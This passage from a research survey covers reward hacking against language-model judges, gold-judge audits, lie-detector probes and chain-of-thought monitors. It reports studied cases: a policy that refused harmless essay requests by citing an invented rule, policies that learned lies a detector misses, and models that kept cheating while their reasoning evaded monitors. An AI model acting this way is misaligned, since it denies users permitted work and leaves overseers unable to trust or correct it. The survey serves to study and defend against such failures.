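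Wang and colleagues found that judges favor answers from their own model family, but they found no sign that a policy can exploit a judge from its own family more easily, as might happen if the two had the same blind spots. Under best-of-n sampling, judges overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than judges from other families did. This gap was already present in single, unselected answers and barely changed as n increased to 256.

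When a judge compares answers from different models, a fixed bonus for its own family can turn a tie into a win for that family. The bonus does not affect which of a single policy's answers ranks first, because they all receive it equally. Consistent with this, the capture index differed by at most 0.027 between same-family and other-family pairs.

Reinforcement learning could have changed this by letting the policy find blind spots it shares with the judge. But at 4 nats, the capture index was only 0.002 higher for same-family pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.100 to 0.101. That interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

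The amount of preference data made a much larger difference. When the researchers selected the best of 64 answers, judges trained on 5,000 preference pairs had an average capture index of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000.

These findings are compatible with those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who varied how closely the judges were related to each other, whereas Wang and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the policy. When a frozen judge and a held-out judge share the same pretraining, they tend to overrate the same answers, so the held-out judge misses those errors. A policy can find a judge's errors without resembling the judge, because it writes many answers and training reinforces whichever ones score well.

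Kinship between judges could still have affected Wang and colleagues' results, because one of their gold models came from the Qwen family and the other from the Llama family. If a gold model made the same errors as a frozen judge, the capture index would be too low. Wang and colleagues repeated the kinship analysis with each gold model alone and with judges from the unrelated Gemma family, and the results were in the same direction.

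Another experiment found that a mismatch between judge and policy can do harm. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy called Tulu 3 against 17 reward models. Reward models built on a version of Tulu 3 improved its results on standard tests. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often did not, even when they scored very well on a reward-model benchmark. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch lay in their later training. Wang and colleagues gave all their models the same later training data, which may be why they saw nothing similar.

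### Checking a few answers against a gold judge

Since frozen judges can share errors, Wang and colleagues also tested how much occasional gold checks help during training. They trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen judge and audited each answer with probability p. An unaudited answer received the frozen judge's score. An audited answer received the gold score, minus a penalty if the frozen judge had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The penalty was F times the excess over that tolerance. They kept p × F equal to 1, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. For example, if the judge overrated an answer by 0.5 more than the tolerance, the penalty was 25 standard deviations at p = 2% and 2.5 at p = 20%.

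Because the gold score was now part of the training reward, it was no longer a neutral measure. The main outcome was therefore how often two Gemma judges preferred the final policy's answer to the starting policy's.

| Training reward | Answers audited | Preferred to the starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge only | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
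| Audits with F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Minimum of two judges | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the preference rate by about 3.9 percentage points. One likely reason is that a rare, huge fine lets a few fined answers dominate a training update. Another possible reason is that more frequent audits put more gold scores into the reward. At an audit probability of 5%, gold scores without fines added only 1.4 points, so the fines seem to matter more. However, the researchers did not run this control at 20%, where the extra gold scores could have helped more.

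Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen judge scored it much higher than a second frozen judge, from the Llama family, did. This gave the best result of any partial audit, but it required more checks than planned because the two judges disagreed more as training went on. Per audit, it was no more effective than random checking. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the disagreement threshold, as would happen if the policy were learning to avoid audits, but the evidence for this was weak.

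Using the minimum of the Qwen and Llama judges' scores as the reward, with no gold checks, did worse than using the Qwen judge alone according to the Gemma judges. However, the gold score was higher for the minimum (1.78) than for the Qwen judge alone (1.67). The minimum was tested in only two training runs, which differed considerably. Answers from those runs averaged 728 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 424 for the Qwen judge alone and 847 when the Qwen policy trained against the Llama judge alone, so the Llama judge may have set the reward much of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test the mean of the two scores, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found generally better than the minimum.

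Rentschler and Roberts got better results than Wang and colleagues with fewer checks. They showed the judge the correct answer to a random share of their mathematics problems before asking it whether the policy's answer was right. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had otherwise ended in collapse when the judge saw correct answers for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it saw them for only 1%. These checks used exact answers to school mathematics problems, while Wang and colleagues' audits relied on two reward models' scores for open-ended replies.

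## Training a model to please a language-model judge

A gold score can't reveal a frozen judge's errors if the policy has also learned to fool the gold judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose scores from both judges kept rising. When they read the answers, they found that one of these policies had stopped doing what users asked.

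### Training the judges and the policies

The experiment follows the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues, but its judges are language models that write out a grade. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller models from the Qwen3 family to imitate it in two ways:

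- **Judges without reasoning**, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the grade directly.
- **Reasoning judges**, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grade, which is a form of distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded grades close to the gold judge's, but its main effect was to reduce malformed outputs.

Three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained against these frozen judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, if a judge split its probability equally between 7 and 8, the reward was 7.5. The gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts as training went on.

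In early trials, policies learned to write answers that manipulated the judge. The researchers therefore clearly marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judges to treat manipulative answers as very poor.

### When both scores rise

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. Most reached the maximum grade of 9 from the frozen judge, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

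With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Yang and colleagues took a widening gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of exploitation, and by that test these policies had really improved.

Liu and colleagues then read answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. In its written reasoning, the gold judge treated the rule as real and found nothing manipulative, and it gave the answer a 9.

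The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers the researchers inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. The slow early rise in the gold score may have partly reflected real improvement, but by step 1,100 the policy was refusing harmless requests and getting high grades for it.

### An outside benchmark makes the same mistake

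The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts. The judge in this test was GPT-4.1, which compared two answers instead of grading one. The scores below show how often it preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
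| Llama policy trained against a judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy trained against a judge that grades single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger Llama model | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy that refused to write essays beat Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. The policies built on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did worse on the benchmark, so policies that succeeded against the gold judge did not always do well on the benchmark.

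The policy in the second row was trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It learned to add requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements, which counted against the other answer. On scores alone, the policy, which also has 8 billion parameters, appeared to have nearly caught up with o3.

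An outside benchmark can also miss a known exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a judge give a bonus to answers that praised themselves, and the policy learned to collect it. This policy scored lower than one trained without the bonus on a test of following instructions (23.7 compared with 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5). The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may also have favored self-praise. But when they repeated the experiment with medical questions, the self-praising policy did worse on Arena-Hard too.

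### What the gold judge's reasoning contributed

To test whether distillation mattered, Liu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. These judges learned to match the gold judge's grades but never saw its reasoning. Policies trained against them got high scores only from the frozen judge, as did policies trained against judges without reasoning.

The researchers also gave a non-reasoning judge a checklist that the gold judge had written for each prompt. In another test, they distilled judges from shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning.

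The table shows how closely each of these judges agrees with the gold judge on 738 ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For example, if the squared difference between two judges' grades averages 1, and would average 8 by chance, alpha is 0.875. The table multiplies alpha by 100.

| Frozen judge | Gold judge's reasoning in training | Agreement | Result according to the gold judge |
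|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | None | 87.8 | Exploitation |
| 14B, no reasoning, with checklists | None | 89.7 | Exploitation |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | None | 86.0 | Exploitation |
| 8B, distilled | Short | 79.9 | Exploitation |
| 8B, distilled | Medium | 86.0 | Better, but below the long version |
| 8B, distilled | Long | 89.3 | Score kept rising |
| 4B, distilled | Long | 85.9 | Score kept rising |

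Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86, and each led to a different result. The policy trained against the judge with the highest agreement exploited it, while training against a much smaller judge with lower agreement produced the policy that fooled the gold judge. Agreement on ordinary answers therefore did not predict whether the gold score would keep rising or whether the answers would get better.

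### Why agreement on ordinary answers predicts so little

Agreement is an average over typical answers, but a policy needs to find only one kind of bad answer that the judge accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measures this directly. The researchers added small numbers of worthless answers of 14 kinds to a policy's fine-tuning data. They defined each kind's exposure as its share of the policy's answers multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

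Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If one kind of worthless answer makes up 3% of them and passes the judge 60% of the time, it is rewarded about 4.6 times per step. A second kind that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times. The policy should therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the kind of exploit with the highest exposure appeared first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first kind in only six. Ordinary accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting what the policy would exploit. On hard problems, for example, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted some of the worthless answers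 far more often.

Agreement also doesn't measure how finely a judge distinguishes between answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each checklist item with ratings from 0 to 10. When the smaller model gpt-oss-20b was the judge, its ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs score differences between answers to the same prompt, and true-or-false verdicts produce more ties. However, the outside grader in these comparisons was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled.

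Large differences in judges' accuracy can still matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b judging answers against a checklist for each question. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of checklist items, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1%.

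During training, the researchers looked at the items each frozen judge had newly credited. The share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. Ordinary accuracy can therefore help rule out a poor judge, even if it can't reliably rank judges with similar scores.

### Inherited flaws or common flaws

One explanation for Liu and colleagues' results is that the distilled judges inherited the gold judge's flaws along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge would also fool the large one. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed with the gold judge almost as often, but policies trained against them did not fool it, which supports this explanation. Training against an untuned Qwen3-4B reasoning judge also led to only small gains in the gold score.

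Another possibility is that the flaw is common to language-model judges. They receive the answer as text alongside their instructions, so they may all give too much weight to statements in the answer about the rules or its own quality. The result with GPT-4.1 supports this explanation, because GPT-4.1 was not used in training the judges or the policy.

But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, or if they are individually more accurate. GPT-4.1's result is therefore weaker evidence for a common flaw than the same result from an unrelated judge would be.

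Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that even leading judges from different providers made correlated errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which Qwen3 policies learned to pass a judge's checks on school mathematics problems without becoming more accurate. Judges from other model families also missed the errors.

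Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 checklist items that their frozen judges had wrongly credited. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied the required point, or was only roughly on topic. The researchers attribute this pattern to general limits of checklist grading, but both judges again came from OpenAI.

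The results for judges trained by reinforcement learning alone don't rule out a flaw shared by all the judges. If a judge also has an easier flaw, the policy may exploit that one first and never learn the strategy that works on every judge. Distillation could have removed the easier flaws and left the shared one. The long delay before the gold score rose sharply fits this explanation, but it also fits inheritance, because a policy can take a long time to find any rare strategy.

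Researchers could separate the explanations by showing the finished policy's answers to judges that never learned from gpt-oss-120b, including models from other developers. Inheritance would be the likelier explanation if those judges mostly rejected the answers, while broad acceptance would suggest a common flaw. Arena-Hard-V2 can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, so rerunning the benchmark with Gemini would be an easy start.

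A more demanding test would distill new judges from another developer's model and train new policies against them. If judges inherit the flaw from their teacher, those policies should fool the new teacher but not gpt-oss-120b. If they fooled both, the flaw would probably be common to language models. Both explanations could also be partly right. For example, all language models might have the flaw, and distillation might make the small judge's version of it more like its teacher's.

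### Cases where people saw an improvement

Training against a language-model judge can also produce answers that people prefer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans, using checklists drawn from published papers that the policy could not see. Plans over 750 words lost points because plans had grown longer and longer in early experiments.

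Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the model's plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average grade was 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. A later version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

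The improvement was uneven. The trained model's plans won 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility and 43.7% on clarity. During training, the frozen judge's scores for cost and effort efficiency had risen, while those from a stronger held-out judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had fallen. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge around step 120, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, and the experts never rated a later one. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, stopping before the sudden rise might also have avoided the worst answers, but the gold score gave no reason to stop.

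A much smaller judge may work as well, though the evidence comes from checklist scores rather than people's preferences. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a judge from a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a simple classifier that read its internal representation. Training against this judge raised the policy's checklist score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts reached 0.594.

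Judges may still exaggerate a real gain. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind test in which non-expert raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting policy in 8.7%. The majority verdict of four language-model judges favored each policy more often than the raters did, the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting policy in 13.3%. *MENLO* (2025), which used trained judges to improve answers in many languages, found that judges tended to overestimate the improvement relative to human raters.

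The checklist itself can also cause the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave their panel of three models the checklists, it preferred the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklists, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

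Judging without a checklist is also unreliable. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with versions by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. When the same two models judged the sections, they preferred the model-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. The researchers then adjusted the judges' checklists using a training set of expert-written sections. With the new checklists, the judges scored the human sections higher on papers outside the training set.

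## Training with lie detectors and reasoning monitors

Liu and colleagues gave their judges only finished answers, and a policy learned to write answers that deceived the judges. A judge can also examine a model's internal computations or written reasoning, which may reveal a lie even when the answer is convincing. Training with such a judge could make models more honest, but they may instead learn to tell lies that the judge misses.

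### How a probe detects lies

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest lie detector is a linear probe, which computes a score, z = w · h + b, from one such list, h. Researchers fit w and b so that the score is higher for deceptive answers than for honest ones. The probe can be this simple because the model has already done most of the interpretation of the text.

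Lowering the probe's cutoff raises its sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, but causes more false alarms. Sensitivity also depends on the kind of lie. Detectors that do well when researchers instruct a model to lie can do much worse on models that have learned to lie through training.

### Using a detector to label training data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when a lie detector helps to label a model's training data. Its dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 conversations written by several leading language models. Each gives an AI assistant some background facts, a user's question about them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened,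 the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the facts provided, whatever the model "intended".

The experiment imitates a developer who has two kinds of human labelers. Cheap labelers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive labelers recognize the lie. The developer can't afford to have the expensive labelers check everything, so the detector decides what they see:

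1. The expensive labelers check 5% of the data, and the developer trains a probe on the results.
2. The probe scores the remaining answers, and the expensive labelers review those it flags.
3. Each answer gets a reward of 2 if it is a lie the probe missed, 1 if it is truthful, and −1 if it is a lie the probe caught.
4. A simulated labeler chooses between the two answers in each pair, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward.

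Under the usual formula for reward models, a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and the truth beats a caught lie 88% of the time. The probe reads the original model's activations and is used only for labeling. The policy can therefore fool it only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations.

Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B with either DPO, which uses the labeled pairs directly, or GRPO, which requires first training a reward model on them. In GRPO, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To measure honesty, they used GPT-4o to check the trained models' answers against the facts. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

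The table shows three of the resulting policies, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers, often because the facts described the assistant as forced to lie. The final policy was therefore more honest than the original, though some of the improvement may come from the ordinary fine-tuning before GRPO.

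*Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of its study, reports that GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector's sensitivity was 60% to 70%, but in fewer than 25% when it was above 80%. DPO policies lied about half as often on average, and their rate changed more gradually with sensitivity. When a GRPO policy lied, the detector almost never caught it at the cutoff used in the labeling. At low sensitivity, then, training hid the deception and made it much more common.

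The strength of the KL penalty, β, also affected lying under GRPO. When the detector's sensitivity was about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of lies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The effect was much smaller at a sensitivity of about 91%. Under DPO, β had no significant effect.

### Why some policies became honest

Lying at random beats telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. A detected lie gets a reward of −1, an undetected lie gets 2, and the truth gets 1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is therefore −1 · t + 2 · (1 − t) = 2 − 3t, which is −0.1 at a sensitivity of 70%. The GRPO policies still lied in most of their answers at that sensitivity, so they must have learned to favor the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

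To learn the detector's mistakes, the reward model needs examples of lies the detector missed. With about 60,000 deceptive answers in the data, a detector with 60% sensitivity misses about 24,000, while one with 95% sensitivity misses about 3,000. In another test, Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact reward for each answer instead of a noisy choice between two. The detector then had to be more sensitive for the policies to become honest. In this test, the reward model had learned the detector's mistakes more accurately, which made the policies more likely to hide their lies.

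Exploration then lets the policy use what the reward model has learned. GRPO compares several of the policy's own answers to the same prompt, so a lie that scores well becomes more common and the policy can try variations of it. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of answers per prompt. It learns the general preference for lies or for truth, but Cundy and Gleave think it mostly fails to learn which lies go undetected. Repeated attempts can also defeat screening of training data. In an October 2026 stress test at Anthropic, a model that could keep trying eventually produced data that passed a safety screen but made a smaller model misaligned.

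A KL penalty limits how far training can shift the policy toward lies the detector misses. Under the earlier formula, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose 99% of the starting model's answers are truthful, 1% are lies the detector would miss, and these lies earn one more point of reward than truthful answers. At β = 0.5, the extra point multiplies the odds of a lie by e², or about 7, and lies make up 7% of the best policy's answers. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and lies make up 99.6%.

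Cundy and Gleave normally used β = 0.1. By this calculation, the best policy would lie almost all the time even against their most sensitive detector, because the detector still misses a few lies. The trained policies became honest anyway, probably because the reward model had seen too few missed lies to recognize them reliably.

Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models may learn to exploit a detector from fewer examples. But detectors also improve as models grow. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, rose from 0.981 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. Cundy and Gleave trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size in how often the policies lied.

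High sensitivity can also increase lying if flagged answers are penalized automatically instead of being sent for expensive review. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful answers, a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, automatic penalties would save 48,600 reviews. In preliminary tests, they worked about as well as the original procedure up to a sensitivity of about 90%. Above that, the share of lies rose again. False alarms become common at that sensitivity, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that penalizing truthful answers taught the reward model more about how the detector worked.

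### Scores that drift past the cutoff

A detector's scores can remain useful even when its verdicts fail, as with Chai and colleagues' detector of generated faces. Most lies from the GRPO policy in the table's first row scored below the cutoff, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

A detector's scores can drift even when the detector plays no part in training, because training changes the activations it reads. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines models that learned to bluff during reinforcement learning, answering problems that could not be solved from the information provided. A probe trained on the original model distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, giving solvable ones positive scores. In the ten runs where one model learned to bluff, the average score for unsolvable problems drifted to between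 +2 and +13, so the original cutoff of 0 would label a typical unsolvable problem as solvable. But solvable problems averaged between +22 and +27, and the probe still separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Recalibrating the probe might therefore have been enough to correct the error.

### Training on the probe's score directly

A developer can also train a model to lower a probe's score on the model's own activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with the loss max(0, 1 + z) for each token, where z is the probe's score, so tokens scoring −1 or below add nothing. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions limits other changes. Training against the probe lets the optimizer move the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the answer, an option that Cundy and Gleave's policies lacked.

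Training against frozen probes largely hid harmfulness from those probes without removing it. Researchers took two models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them against probes for harmfulness. The probe loss fell to zero, but another language model still rated the harmfulness of the models' answers above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly trained probes could also still detect the harmfulness.

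The results improved when the researchers kept updating the probes. After each change to the model, they ran the same labeled examples through it again and adjusted the probe to the new activations. They tried this for honesty with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, using the MASK benchmark, in which the model is first asked what it takes to be true and then pressured to say otherwise. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions barely changed. The honesty gains are large, though they may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the best versions using the same 100 MASK prompts.

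The answers also became more honest in substance. For example, when a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one, while the trained model objected that the dinosaur was real.

After training, a fresh probe could still tell honest text from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. This would have meant failure in the experiments on erasing gender, but here the aim was to change how the model behaves, and a model can stop lying while still representing the difference between a lie and the truth. Developers can then keep using probes as monitors. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, similarly found that probes regained high accuracy when they were retrained after the model had been trained against them. In their experiments, training on preferences preserved the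 probes' usefulness better than ordinary supervised training did.

Training with the updated probes also reduced harmfulness, but more often by replacing it with other behavior. The models often reinterpreted a harmful request as a harmless one or produced disrupted text, and they almost never refused outright. A probe can identify unwanted behavior without specifying a good alternative. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and the models' answers stayed coherent and relevant.

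The same paper reports that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also found that training against probes can lead to evasion, depending on the detector, the training method and regularization.

### Rewarding fewer false statements

A frozen probe can work as a reward if it reads a frozen model's activations, because the policy cannot improve its score by altering them. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this design to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. False claims include lies, but also mistakes that a model repeats from its training data.

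Prasad and colleagues began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified the factual claims in the model's answers and checked them. The researchers trained probes on these results to find claims and estimate which were false. When the probes flag a claim, the policy chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then writes a response. Two other probes, which read the original model's activations, reward good retractions and corrections. A language model also scores whether the response is readable and on topic, so the policy can't get a high reward for nonsense.

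The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction as follows:

- **10 points** came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- **35 points** came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- **13 points** came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

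Only the 10 points describe a change in what the policy writes without the monitoring system. With that system and no reinforcement learning, the original model already made about 31% fewer false claims. In one test, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the policy handled 42% of those badly.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from excessive caution. Without inserted corrections, the trained policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so the two were about equal in overall quality.

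The researchers also used Gemini with web search to measure the reduction in false claims. Gemini can look up facts, which makes it a better check than the probes' own scores, but it used largely the same instructions and tools as when it labeled the probes' training data. The policy could therefore have benefited from errors that Gemini made both times. To reduce this risk, the researchers audited many of the verdicts by hand. The reward probes also chose equally good corrections when they read the trained policy's activations, which suggests that training had not disrupted the signals the probes rely on. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but they say this could change with more optimization.

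### Monitoring written reasoning

A language model can also monitor another model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a programming test without solving the problem. People can read a chain of thought, unlike activations, but training the monitored model also shapes what it writes there.

Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI added a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward to penalize reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, a problem known as obfuscated reward hacking. The monitor directly affected the reward, whereas Cundy and Gleave's detector affected only the labels.

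A monitor can miss cheating even when the model wasn't trained against that monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two copies of each of three models. They rewarded one copy for following the instructions and the other for violating them in a particular way. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In two other tasks, the flawed reward went to biased grading and to code that failed some of its tests. The reward depended only on the output, so nothing directly encouraged the model to conceal its reasoning.

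By the end of training, the copies with flawed rewards cheated in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating outputs. The reasoning was mostly about the stated task or became very short. Innocent-looking reasoning after training against a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the cheating has stopped. It also doesn't prove that the monitor caused the concealment, since a flawed reward alone can have a similar effect.

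Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the policy what the reward appears to favor. Another language model looks at outputs with high and low rewards, infers a description of the reward, and adds it to the prompts during training. The policy then learns to mention the reward in its reasoning. The method improved two measures of monitor performance by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. It makes cheating easier to see but doesn't correct the reward that encourages it.

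*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes rewarding disclosure. The prompt includes something that could influence the model, such as a hint. A frozen language model checks separately whether the final answer follows that influence and whether the reasoning admits it:

| Final answer follows the influence | Reasoning admits it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
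| No | No | 0 |

An answer that follows the hint earns six more points if the reasoning discloses this. But following the hint and disclosing it also earns four more points than ignoring the hint, so this reward could strengthen the hint's influence on the answer.

### Accidental pressure on reasoning

Companies have also accidentally put optimization pressure on models' reasoning by letting graders read it during training. OpenAI discovered that this had happened during part of the training of several released models, and it found no clear sign that they had become harder to monitor. The mistake affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence from outside the company. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of episodes for three of its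 models.

OpenAI found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed about the same. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but pointed out that neither test would detect a rare effect. If 0.1% of the affected episodes mentioned a harmful goal, and the grader penalized only those, it would penalize 1.5 episodes in every 100,000, too few to change average scores. But in a run of 100 million episodes, the model would receive 1,500 such penalties, which might teach it to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed such evidence.

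### Whether training teaches a model to serve its grader

A model can behave honestly because its training made it honest or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both kinds of model give the same answers, so neither a held-out judge nor a human reader can tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

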